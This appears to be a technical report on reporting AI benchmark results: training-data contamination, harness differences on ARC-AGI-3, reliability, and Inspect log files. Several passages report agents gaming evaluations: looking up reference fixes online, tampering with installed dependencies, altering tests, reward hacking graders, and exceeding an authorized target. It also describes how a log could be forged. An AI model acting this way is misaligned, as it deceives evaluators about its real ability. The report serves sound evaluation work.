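The most direct check is to search the training data for the test questions. A developer typically looks for a run of words from each question and flags the question if the run appears. Short runs produce false alarms because they match common phrases, and long runs miss questions that were paraphrased or translated. Outsiders usually can't do this search because most developers keep their training data private. Some try to infer exposure from how predictable the text is to a model, but *Cross-Context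 Verification* (2026) points out that this requires token probabilities, which most API-only models don't provide.

A match also doesn't mean the score is inflated. Anthropic found most of the question-and-answer pairs from CharXiv Reasoning, a benchmark about scientific charts, in its training data. It then rewrote 100 questions so that the correct answer changed, for example by asking about the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Claude Mythos Preview and two competitors all scored higher on the rewritten questions than on the originals. So memorization probably helped little, although the rewritten questions may have been slightly easier.

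### Asking the model what it remembers

OpenAI's questioning of three models was a recall test, which needs no access to training data. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic recall test on SWE-bench Verified. They revealed each issue to a model piece by piece, without the code, and human experts noted when the model produced details it had not yet been shown. Every model they tested showed signs of memory on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled specific lines of the patch or details of the tests on more than 18%.

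The 18% figure is the stronger evidence. The weakest sign the experts accepted was naming the right file or function, which a model that knows Django well might guess from a line or two of the issue. Knowing a popular library is also a legitimate programming skill.

Failing to get a model to recall a test question is weak evidence that it never saw the question in training, since a different prompt might have worked. Low similarity between a model's solution and the reference is also weak evidence, because a model can remember the idea behind a fix and write different code. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a newer coding benchmark, found little similarity in its own tasks and took this as a sign that models were not copying, but it accepts that contamination is still possible.

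For questions with short answers, an evaluator can test for memorization by taking away the tools that the model is supposed to need. BrowseComp tests whether an agent can find obscure facts on the web. Without web access or time to think, Claude Mythos Preview still answered 24.0% of the questions correctly. Some of those responses contained long chains of deduction. Counting only the short responses gave 15.1%, which Anthropic considers a better upper bound on memorization.

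### Writing a parallel test

Comparing scores on old and new questions measures more directly how seeing the questions in training affects the score. The best-known example is GSM1k, from *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote about a thousand new problems to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a public benchmark of school mathematics. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems, but many leading models showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's own text tended to have larger drops, which suggests that memorization contributed.

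New coding tasks are much harder to write than school mathematics problems, so Chen and colleagues disguised existing ones. Their software rewords the issue, renames files and functions, reorders the code and rewrites the parts near the bug without changing what they do. A class called "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite". All four models they tested solved fewer of the disguised tasks than of the originals.

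| Model | Original tasks | Disguised tasks | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

The Gemini model took only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so its larger drop isn't comparable with the others.

Renaming caused most of the drop in performance, but there is another possible explanation for this. Any reader can infer from the name "QuerySet" that the class has to do with database queries, while "LedgerSuite" is misleading, so the disguise could make the task harder even for a model that had never seen the code. Chen and colleagues tested this with 110 tasks created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.27% of them both with and without the disguise, and the researchers concluded that the disguise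 does not make tasks intrinsically harder.

That control is limited by its small size and its use of only one model. GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its successes on SWE-bench Verified. Losing a quarter of 17.27% would be a drop of about four points, or four to five tasks out of 110, which chance could easily hide. Chen and colleagues' results make it likely that familiarity raises scores on SWE-bench Verified, but the drops in the table don't give the exact size of the effect.

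### Answers found during the test

An agent with internet access can look up the answer during the test without having memorized it. This is especially easy in benchmarks based on GitHub issues, because the projects published the fixes long ago. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study from the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain found that Claude Opus 4.8 looked up the fix in 63% of its successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro.

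*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) measured how a frontier model's results changed when GitHub was blocked. With access to GitHub, the model copied the reference solution on 351 of the tasks it solved. Without access, it solved only 237 of those 351. The loss of 114 tasks equals almost 16 percentage points on the 731-task benchmark, although some of the loss may be ordinary variation between runs. The model solved the other two-thirds without the answer it had copied, so copying a solution does not prove that the model needed it.

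Even when websites are blocked, an agent may find the fix in its copy of the project, which may include later versions. Epoch AI therefore deletes that history and allows no network access. Dan and colleagues did the same, but some agents that could no longer download a fix tampered with the project's installed dependencies instead. The new version of the benchmark therefore lets agents connect only to the model and grades each patch on a fresh copy of the project.

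Some benchmarks require web access. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, Anthropic gave the agent search tools but blocked sites known to discuss the questions. It also had a model read every transcript, and marked an answer wrong if the agent had found it on such a site.

An evaluator who suspects that an agent looked up the answers can rerun the test without web access. Evaluators have no equivalent check for test questions seen in training, because nobody can remove one benchmark from a trained model's knowledge and leave the rest unchanged.

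### 95% on the flagged items

Suppose the developer of the model that scored 80% on 500 items searches the training data for those items and flags 100 of them. The model got 95 of the flagged items right and 305 of the other 400.

| Items | Number | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 95 | 95% |
| Clean | 400 | 305 | 76.25% |
| All | 500 | 400 | 80% |

The gap is 18.75 points, with a 95% interval of about 12.8 to 24.7 if the items are independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If exposure caused the whole gap, the model would have scored about 76.25% on the flagged items without exposure, and the headline score is 3.75 points too high.

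However, the flagged items may be easier. Well-known facts and standard exercises appear on many websites, which makes them more likely to match the training data and easier to answer. An older model, trained before any of the items were public, can help show whether difficulty or contamination explains the gap. If it scores 88% on the flagged items and 69% on the rest, the gap existed before any exposure. If it scores about the same on both sets, contamination becomes the more likely cause.

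The method of flagging can also create a gap between the flagged and clean scores. A detector that looks for answers resembling the reference will mostly flag correct answers, because wrong ones seldom resemble it. The flagged items would then have a high score even if the model had memorized nothing. The clean score still includes any contaminated items that the search missed.

### What a contamination note should hold

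In 2024 few developers published anything that would allow this kind of analysis. Andy Zhang and colleagues examined 30 developers in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) and found that only nine reported how much their training data overlapped with the tests. Four of the nine had released their training data, and five had published overlap statistics and the method behind them.

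A developer that reports contamination may still report it differently for each benchmark. Anthropic's system card has a full analysis for SWE-bench and the rewritten items for CharXiv. It gives no score for MMMU-Pro, a test with images from textbooks and exams, because many of the images were in the training data and Anthropic couldn't write a representative set of new items. Programs that collect scores can't interpret these explanations, which are written for human readers.

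A result record could store the same information in a short note. For the running example, with invented dates, it might be:

```json
{"contamination": {
  "benchmark_released": "2025-03-01",
  "oldest_item_public": "2019-06-15",
  "training_cutoff": "2026-01-31",
  "checked_by": "developer",
  "method": "13-word overlap with training data",
  "threshold": "1 match",
  "n_flagged": 100, "share_flagged": 0.20,
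  "score_flagged": 0.95, "score_clean": 0.7625,
  "web_access": "none",
  "flagged_items": "flagged_ids.csv"}}
```

The dates show whether exposure was possible, but the benchmark's release date isn't enough by itself. The issues and fixes in SWE-bench were on GitHub before anyone made them into a test, so a model whose training ended before the benchmark came out could still have seen the answers.

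A developer who reports the share of flagged items must also report the method and threshold, since a stricter search flags more items. Otherwise, the developer could get a low share by choosing a search that finds little. If nobody checked, the developer should say so in the note. The note should also describe what the agent could reach, not just whether it had web access, because an agent that could reach only the model had fewer ways to cheat than one that could reach everything except a list of blocked sites.

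The last field addresses a complaint about Anthropic's later announcement of Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic wrote that the model's improvement over its predecessor held after excluding problems that showed signs of memorization. *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* objects that the company still reported 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro without identifying those problems. With a list of their identifiers, anyone who had another model's results on each problem could remove the same ones and make a paired comparison on the rest.

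### Should evaluators publish every item?

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues argue in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) that evaluators should normally publish each item, the exact input, the model's response and the score. To show that this is practical, they built an archive called OpenEval. They reported 10 million responses to 155,000 items in an early version of the paper, and 10.7 million responses from 444 models in a later one.

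Each OpenEval record starts with a test item and lists the responses to it, along with the model's settings and the scoring method. The site's description of the format includes temperature, tools and any judge model, but no training cut-off or contamination flag.

Jiang and colleagues used the archive to examine a task from the older benchmark bAbI that is meant to test simple deduction. An item might state that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then ask what Emily is afraid of. When they grouped the items by which models got them right, the groups largely matched the correct answers, such as "sheep" or "wolf". The scores therefore depended partly on which animals a model tended to name.

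One objection to publishing test questions is that later models could train on them, which is why NAAIMES keeps its questions private. Jiang and colleagues reply that developers can filter questions out of training data only if they know what the questions are, and that outsiders need the test data to investigate suspected contamination. But filtering depends on developers making the effort, and it is imperfect even then. Anthropic filters its training data and still found signs of memorization in all three SWE-bench benchmarks. Unlike Jiang and colleagues, OpenAI favors privately written tests, with password protection for any that people post online.

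Keeping a benchmark private also makes its faults harder to find. Outsiders could examine the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro because the tasks were public. If a private benchmark had the same share of broken tasks, only its owner could notice.

Jiang and colleagues accept several compromises, including a private set of held-out items, access for verified researchers and publication after a fixed delay. A delay suits benchmarks that saturate quickly. The best scores on SWE-bench Verified went from about 33% to 94% in 20 months, so publishing its items after two years would have done little harm. But outsiders could not have checked the scores while people still relied on them. Verified access would allow such checks if the researchers were independent of both the developer and the benchmark's owner. In the meantime, evaluators could publish tables of item scores with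 a contamination flag for each item.

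## One model under two test setups: ARC-AGI-3

A test setup can limit what a coding agent can access, for example by blocking GitHub. It can also change what an agent can remember, which has moved scores on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 by 30 points or more.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The games have no instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The benchmark measures whether the agent finishes and how few actions it needs. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it did so on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and scored 70.3% on ARC Prize's standard setup.

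| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The 97.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that doesn't list the test setup. It is almost certainly an adapted score, because the same column has the adapted scores for the other two models.

Astra therefore beats Fable by 2.3 points on the adapted setup and loses by 10.9 on the standard one. In November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave a lower standard score for Fable, 79%, but that would still put it almost 9 points ahead. The table doesn't list costs. It also has no error bars, so Astra's small lead on the adapted setup could be due to chance.

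### What the model keeps between moves

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a September report by ARC Prize on the previous version of Astra, describes both setups. ARC Prize calls them harnesses, although they also serve as scaffolds. In the Standard harness, the model writes notes and chooses which to carry forward through the game. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. When the conversation gets long, the adapter uses compaction, which replaces older material with a summary.

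Suppose an agent works out on move 40 that a switch rotates a block. In the Standard harness, it has to record this in its notes or discover it again later. With the Provider Adapter, the reasoning that led to the discovery is still available on move 41.

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort and published the total cost of each run. This report rounds those costs to the nearest $100.

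| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

Reasoning effort changed the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness and by only 3 with the Provider Adapter, so no fixed correction could convert one score into the other. The most expensive adapter run cost less than the cheapest standard run. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same effort, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times faster, probably because the model didn't have to repeat its earlier reasoning.

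ARC Prize gave no error bars for these runs either, so readers can't tell whether chance explains why Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning in the Standard harness. The 99.9% that OpenAI advertised is the best of six adapter scores. Choosing the best of several runs favors lucky ones, but these six scores are so close that it makes little difference.

### The dispute over the standard setup

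The Provider Adapter followed a complaint from OpenAI, whose earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 despite having solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a rerun with retained reasoning and compaction switched on. In the rerun, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. This was a first-party result, but ARC Prize's own tests of GPT-6 Astra later showed a large effect from the same two features.

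According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. But the shared setup may not have been entirely neutral, since The Decoder also describes a disagreement over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface that lacked some of Claude's features.

The Standard harness is still the better choice for ranking models because it gives every model the same interface. It also separates the leading models, which all score close to 100% with an adapter. But it favors models that write good notes, and some of Fable's lead over Astra may come from that skill. ARC Prize defends this requirement by arguing that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

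The adapted score is more useful to a company that will run the model with the same features turned on. It is also a safer basis for judging dangerous capabilities, since a test that discards the model's reasoning can badly underestimate what the model can do. But providers may manage memory differently, and outsiders can't inspect the hidden reasoning the model carries forward. In September ARC Prize decided to publish both scores with labels, which lets readers choose the one that suits their purpose.

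### What else an agent's score depends on

An agent acts, observes the result and acts again, sometimes hundreds of times, so a small difference in the setup can affect everything that follows. A result record for an agent therefore needs more fields than one for a question-answering test, where the model receives one input and returns one answer.

ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote a path-finding program, then added programs for combat and for predicting patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. It had found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels with the Provider Adapter. A PRO-LONG score would not support the same comparison because the human testers had no code interpreter.

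*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that scored 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3. The entry ran an open model on one graphics card for nine hours, with no internet access. Its score is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score, but this doesn't show that the open model is better, because Frieder's agents could keep files and reusable scripts throughout a game and the score comes from the competition's public leaderboard.

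Records of coding agent evaluations need a field for memory and processors, because more generous computing resources raised the success rate by 6 points in Anthropic's experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The record should state both the resources guaranteed to each task and the limit at which the system would stop the task.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* counts tasks that a model didn't complete as incorrect. On ARC-AGI-2, however, ARC Prize excluded Claude Opus 4.8's maximum-effort score when timeouts prevented the model from finishing, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*. The leaderboard has a note that it shows only systems costing less than $10,000 to run, but all twelve GPT-6 Astra runs cost more.

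The notes on Opus 4.8 mention a change to the system prompt for ARC-AGI-3, so even results from the standard setup need a version number. The notes also report scores of 4.9% on the public demonstration games and 1.4% on the semi-private ones, which are harder by design.

**Reasoning effort.** ARC Prize had little time, so it tested Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 only at high effort (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). The model scored 30.2%. GPT-6 Astra gained 8 points in the Standard harness when ARC Prize raised its effort from high to maximum, so Opus 5 may also be able to score higher.

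On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks and handed them to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the system recorded the switch in a separate log event rather than in the response. The evaluators compared models both on the tasks Fable 5 completed alone and on those where Opus 4.8 helped. A record with only one field for the model's name could not distinguish these two kinds of task.

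**Repeated attempts.** An agent that solves the same 80% of tasks every time is more dependable than one with an 80% chance on each task. Over five attempts, the first succeeds every time on 80% of the tasks, and the second on only about 33% (0.8⁵). *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser et al., 2026) tested 14 models in more than 500 runs and proposed twelve measures of reliability, covering consistency between runs, robustness to small changes, predictability of failures and safety. It found that reliability had improved much less than capability.

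Agent benchmarks can publish error bars, though ARC Prize's results lack them. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) gives Fable 5 a score of 65.5% ± 6.2% on a software-engineering benchmark. The next four models score between 40.8% and 45.3%, with margins of over 6 points. If these are ordinary 95% margins, Fable 5's lead is too large to be due to chance, but the order of the other four is uncertain.

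### Runs in which the agent cheated

An agent can pass a task by copying the answer or tampering with the tests. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), from the security startup Gray Swan, covers 25 scenarios and measures how often models cheat.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

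These rates don't apply directly to ARC-AGI-3 or any other benchmark, because opportunities to cheat vary. But they differ enough between models that the same headline score could mean very different things for two models.

Suppose that the running example is now an agent that passed 400 of 500 tasks, with one run per task. A reviewer finds cheating in 55 runs, 40 of which passed. The evaluator could report three different scores:

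| Treatment of cheating | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the passes | 400 / 500 | 80% |
| Count them as failures | 360 / 500 | 72% |
| Drop all 55 runs | 360 / 445 | 80.9% |

Dropping the cheating runs raises the score because it also removes 15 failures. Counting cheating as failure is a better default, but it may underestimate the agent's ability. In the SWE-bench Pro experiment by Dan and colleagues, a model could still solve about two-thirds of the tasks on which it had copied the answer. If that share applied here, the agent would have scored about 77% without cheating. Readers can calculate any of these figures if the record counts passed and failed cheating runs separately.

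The record also has to define cheating. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) warns that GPT-6.2 Astra is prone to reward hacking (getting a high score in ways the task's designer didn't intend) and is very good at pleasing AI graders. Gray Swan found that the same model had the lowest cheating rate. Both may be right if they are referring to different behavior.

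Safeguards can affect these counts too. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and GPT-6 Astra never did. It is unclear from the comparison whether Astra also ran without them.

### Fields that identify the setup

Many readers compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but those scores came from different harnesses, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. In the Standard harness, the improvement was 55 points instead of 92. ARC Prize's table also lists both numbers in one column without labeling the harness. The table gives Claude Sonnet 5.5 a score of 72.44%. Sonnet 5.5 slightly outscored GPT-6.2 Astra if that result came from the Standard harness, but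 trailed it by almost 28 points if it came from an adapter.

A result record could prevent this confusion. For the agent in the running example, with invented settings, it might include:

```json
{"benchmark": "Example-Agent-500", "item_set": "private",
 "score": 0.80, "n_items": 500, "attempts_per_item": 1,
 "models_used": ["example-model-2026-10"],
 "reasoning_effort": "high",
 "setup": {
   "type": "provider_adapted",
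   "harness": "example-agent-harness", "version": "3.2",
   "kept_between_steps": ["hidden reasoning", "summary of older steps"],
   "tools": ["code interpreter"], "network": "model only",
   "safeguards": "off"},
 "limits": {"hours_per_item": 2, "tokens_per_item": 2000000,
   "if_reached": "count as failure"},
 "environment": {"cpus": 4, "memory_gb": 16, "memory_limit_gb": 48},
 "total_cost_usd": 9200,
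 "cheating": {"runs": 55, "passes": 40,
   "definition": "copied answer or altered tests",
   "checked_by": "independent reviewer",
   "treatment_in_score": "passes accepted"}}
```

The "type" field alone is enough to separate the two Astra scores, but "provider_adapted" can describe many setups, so the record also lists what the model kept between steps. The version number identifies the exact code and prompt, as long as the evaluator changes it whenever either changes. A program that ranks models can then put results with different setups in separate columns and leave out any record with a blank setup.

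## A log of one run: the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect files

A harness can write most of those fields automatically while it runs a test. Inspect is an open-source harness from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. An Inspect evaluation combines a dataset of items, a solver and a scorer. The solver is the code that prompts the model, and can range from a single question to a complete agent.

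People outside the institute also build on Inspect. *inspect-evals 0.30.0*, a collection of ready-made evaluations, includes capability tests from Google DeepMind. *Inspect*, by the research lab Transluce, explains how to load Inspect logs into Docent, the lab's tool for studying what agents did.

### The blocks of a log

Inspect writes one log for each task it runs. It calls an item a "sample" and a repetition of the whole dataset an "epoch". UK AISI's *Log Files* lists the main blocks:

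| Block | Contents | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| `version` | Version of the file format, currently 2 | Whether a program supports this format |
| `status` | "started", "success", "cancelled" or "error" | Whether the run finished |
| `eval` | Task and its version, dataset, model, limits, code revision, software packages | What the evaluator set out to run |
| `plan` | Solvers and generation settings | The scaffold, temperature and reasoning effort |
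| `results` | Scores, standard errors and counts | The headline score and how many items it covers |
| `stats` | Start and end times, tokens used | When the run took place and how much computation it needed |
| `error` | Error message and technical details | Why a failed run stopped |
| `samples` | Each item's input, correct answer, conversation, output and score | What the model answered and how the scorer treated it |
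| `reductions` | One combined score per item | Which items the model got right |
| `log_updates` | Later edits to tags and metadata, with author and reason | Who relabeled the log and why |

The `eval` block records several details that a bare 80% leaves out, including the number of items in the dataset, any limit on how many the evaluator ran, and the exact version of the evaluation code. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, a field called `dirty` shows whether the code had changes not saved to the project's history. If it did, the version identifier isn't enough to reproduce the run. Evaluators can change some limits during a run, and a separate block, `config_updates`, lists those changes.

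Most of these are the settings the evaluator requested, which may differ from the ones actually used. When Epoch AI's reasoning-effort setting never reached the host, a header would still have contained the intended value. By default, Inspect keeps the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that failed. Those raw requests would probably have shown that the setting was missing. Each sample also lists any other models that took over partway through, as Claude Opus 4.8 did for Claude Fable 5.

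A shortened header for the running example, with invented names, might look like this:

```json
{"version": 2,
 "status": "success",
 "eval": {
   "task": "example_500", "task_version": 1,
   "model": "example/model-2026-10",
   "dataset": {"name": "Example-500", "samples": 500},
   "config": {"epochs": 1},
   "revision": {"type": "git", "commit": "3f2a9c1", "dirty": false},
   "packages": {"inspect_ai": "0.3.287"}},
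 "results": {
   "total_samples": 500, "completed_samples": 500,
   "scores": [{
     "name": "choice", "scorer": "choice",
     "scored_samples": 500, "unscored_samples": 0,
     "metrics": {
       "accuracy": {"name": "accuracy", "value": 0.8, "params": {}},
       "stderr": {"name": "stderr", "value": 0.0179, "params": {}}}}]}}
```

### Why a program should check the status first

Inspect writes a log even when a run crashes or someone interrupts it. Such a log might contain only the first 200 items to finish, and on an agent benchmark those may be the short, easy ones. A program should therefore read `status` before any score. By default, Inspect's function for reading all the samples stops with an error if the status isn't "success".

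Even a successful run may not have scored every item. In a four-item example from UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, the model gets one item right and one wrong, the scoring code crashes on the third, and the judge model gives an unreadable verdict on the fourth. Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5, based on the first two alone. By default a crash stops the whole run, but evaluators can tell Inspect to continue.

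Suppose that 20 of the 500 items crash, the judge fails on another 5, and the model gets 380 of the remaining 475 right. The log can still have the status "success" and an accuracy of 0.80. In the header, only the counts show the problem: 500 total samples, 480 completed, 475 scored and 5 unscored.

Repeated runs make these counts harder to compare. With four epochs, `total_samples` is 2,000 but `scored_samples` is at most 500, because Inspect combines the four scores for each item before counting. This can also hide failures. If an item has one correct answer and one unreadable verdict, the default method counts the item as fully correct and leaves it out of the unscored total.

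### How Inspect calculates the standard error

Most Inspect scorers report accuracy and `stderr`, which UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer* defines as the standard error of the mean, based on the central limit theorem. For 400 correct answers out of 500, `stderr` is 0.0179, or about 1.8 percentage points, as before.

This default treats the items as independent. If they come in clusters, the evaluator has to put a cluster identifier in each item's metadata and replace the default metric with, for example, `stderr(cluster="passage")`. With the 100 passages of the earlier example, the stored standard error would rise to about 0.031. The metric's `params` field would contain the cluster setting, so a reader can tell whether the standard error accounts for clusters.

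Inspect can also calculate a confidence interval if evaluators request one. For right-or-wrong scores, UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* recommends the Wilson interval. If items are clustered, Inspect replaces the number of items with an effective sample size, about 167 in this example. The documentation suggests comparing two models by checking whether their accuracy intervals overlap. A paired comparison is usually more sensitive, and the two models' Inspect logs contain the item scores needed for it.

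When a model answers each item several times, Inspect combines the answers to each item, averaging them by default, before it calculates accuracy and the standard error. Four answers to each of 500 items therefore count as 500 observations, as Miller's method requires. The standard error estimates the uncertainty in generalized accuracy, although the log has no field that identifies it as such. For the 80% model with the U-shaped pattern of difficulty, the standard error would be about 1.4 points.

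An evaluator can turn this step off. Metrics with the default setting then receive all 2,000 answers separately, and a standard error calculated from them would be too small, at about 0.9 points. The evaluator can also combine the answers another way, which the log records in its `reducer` field. If that field contains "pass_at_5", the 0.80 is a pass@k score with five attempts.

### Two file types and one header

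Inspect logs come in two formats. The default, `.eval`, is a compressed archive that is typically an eighth the size of the plain-text `.json` format and lets a program open one sample without loading the rest.

Each call an agent makes to the model includes the whole conversation so far, so if a log stored every call in full, doubling the number of steps would roughly quadruple its size. Newer versions of Inspect store repeated messages only once and use better compression. UK AISI found that these changes made logs about ten times smaller on typical agent benchmarks such as SWE-bench.

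Logs can still reach several gigabytes, so programs often read only the header, which is everything except the samples. The command `inspect log dump --header-only` prints it as JSON from either type of file, and `inspect log schema` prints the schema. Inspect gives an unscored item the value NaN ("not a number"), which standard JSON doesn't allow and the JSON readers built into web browsers can't handle.

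### Retries and edited scores

If a run fails after 300 of the 500 items, the evaluator can retry it, and Inspect will reuse the 300 finished samples. It matches them by identifier, so items need fixed identifiers if the evaluator shuffles the dataset. The retry produces a new log with the same task identifier and leaves the old log in place.

The new log may therefore contain answers from different days, and the provider could have updated the model in between. Each sample has its own start time, so a reader can check whether the dates differ. Inspect can also rerun individual samples after an error, and it keeps the errors from earlier attempts.

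Scores sometimes need correcting after a run, for example because the judge model had a bug. Inspect's edit function changes the score of one sample, keeps the original value and records the edit's time, author and reason. It then recalculates the averages.

UK AISI's *inspect log* describes two commands that could handle the 55 cheating runs from the agent example. The `exclude` command leaves them out of the average, which is then 80.9%. The `zero` command gives each one the score of an agent that did nothing, which would normally bring the average to 72%. Both commands record an author and a reason and rewrite the finished log in place.

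A program that reads only the `results` block could miss that a score was edited. The block contains the new average but no field that flags the edit, although excluded items do increase the unscored count. Inspect keeps the edit history with each sample's score, and `log_updates` covers only tags and metadata.

### Can someone alter a log without detection?

The edit history helps people document their changes, but anyone can alter the file without using Inspect's edit functions. UK AISI warns that "Whoever wrote a log controls every field in it". The author's name recorded for an edit is text supplied by the person making it. The documented fields don't include a digital signature or a hash, which is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. The `etag` field only helps prevent two programs from overwriting each other's changes on Amazon's storage service.

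Inspect can also rewrite the header of an `.eval` file without rewriting the samples. A dishonest evaluator could change the accuracy in the header to 0.90 while the item scores still averaged 0.80. Recalculating the average would expose this, unless the evaluator had changed the item scores too.

Detecting that kind of forgery requires evidence from outside the file. The evaluator could publish a hash of the log as soon as the run ends, or give a copy to someone independent. For many commercial models, the log also contains the identifiers the provider assigned to its responses. A cooperative provider could use these to confirm that the calls took place.

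*PRML pre-registration integration for Inspect AI eval logs* describes an add-on that uses a hash differently. Before the run, the evaluator hashes a claim that specifies the metric, threshold, dataset, model version and number of items. If someone lowers the threshold afterwards, the hash no longer matches. The hash can't reveal changes to the model's answers, because the evaluator creates it before the model has answered.

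Software bugs can alter a log too. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists an October fix for damaged logs that appeared to be empty, and another that month for numbers in `.json` headers that turned into text after someone edited a tag. Validating the log against the schema should catch the second problem.

### How other harnesses store the same information

The EleutherAI harness from the LLaMA case, now usually called lm-evaluation-harness, and Stanford's HELM both write their own file formats.

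| Information | Inspect | lm-evaluation-harness | HELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | `results`, under each scorer | `results`, under each task, for example `acc,none` | `stats.json` |
| Error | `stderr`, beside the accuracy | `acc_stderr,none`, beside the accuracy | Standard deviation between trials, in `stats.json` |
| Task version | `eval.task_version` | `versions` | Scenario and its settings, in `run_spec.json` |
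| Item-level data | `samples`, in the same log | Separate files, if the evaluator saves them | `per_instance_stats.json` and `scenario_state.json` |

HELM's standard deviation isn't comparable with the other two errors. It measures how much the average varies between trials with different solved examples in the prompt, so it leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of items.

lm-evaluation-harness adds the date, random seeds, model settings and code revision to its results, according to lm-evaluation-harness' *Entry Points*. It leaves out standard errors if the evaluator sets the number of bootstrap iterations (random resamples of the scores) to zero. On the command line, evaluators have to request item-level data with `--log_samples` and choose where to save it, as lm-evaluation-harness' *CLI Reference* explains.

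The two harnesses also handle repeated answers differently. lm-evaluation-harness's *Scoring and Metrics* lists a default that uses only the first answer to each item, while Inspect averages all the answers. If a model answered each item four times, the two programs could report different accuracies and standard errors from the same answers. Converting their files to a shared schema such as Every Eval Ever has to preserve that difference.

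### What a log leaves open

Even a complete and unaltered log isn't enough to establish that a benchmark measures what it is meant to. A log from SWE-bench Verified would record that a patch failed a test, but OpenAI needed experienced engineers to determine whether the test was fair. A log also doesn't record what was in the model's training data.

The log also can't show which other runs the evaluator discarded. Suppose the model's true accuracy on the 500 items is 80% and separate runs have a standard error of 1.3 points. The best of ten runs would then score about 82% on average, and its log would look as valid as any other. Inspect can list every log in a folder, but the evaluator decides which logs stay there.

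### Obstacles to publishing a log

File size is a practical problem, especially in agent evaluations, but confidentiality is harder to solve. A log can contain private system prompts, internal file locations and the addresses of private servers. If the evaluator has turned on a debugging setting, error messages may also include API keys, the passwords that programs use to access a model.

Inspect's full samples and its shorter summaries of them both contain the benchmark's questions and correct answers, so publishing either would leak a private benchmark. Publishing only the `.eval` file's header is safer, but the header includes the `reductions` block, which can contain the model's answers and the scorer's explanations. An evaluator could instead copy only the item identifiers and scores from that block into a table like the one evalci uses.

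Retrying a downloaded log carries a risk because it runs code named in the log. UK AISI advises retrying only logs from trusted sources. Since late October 2026, recalculating or editing a log no longer runs such code by default.

lm-evaluation-harness can upload scores and item-level data to separate repositories on Hugging Face. An evaluator can make the scores public and require readers to request access to the questions and answers.

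## One schema for results from many sources: Every Eval Ever

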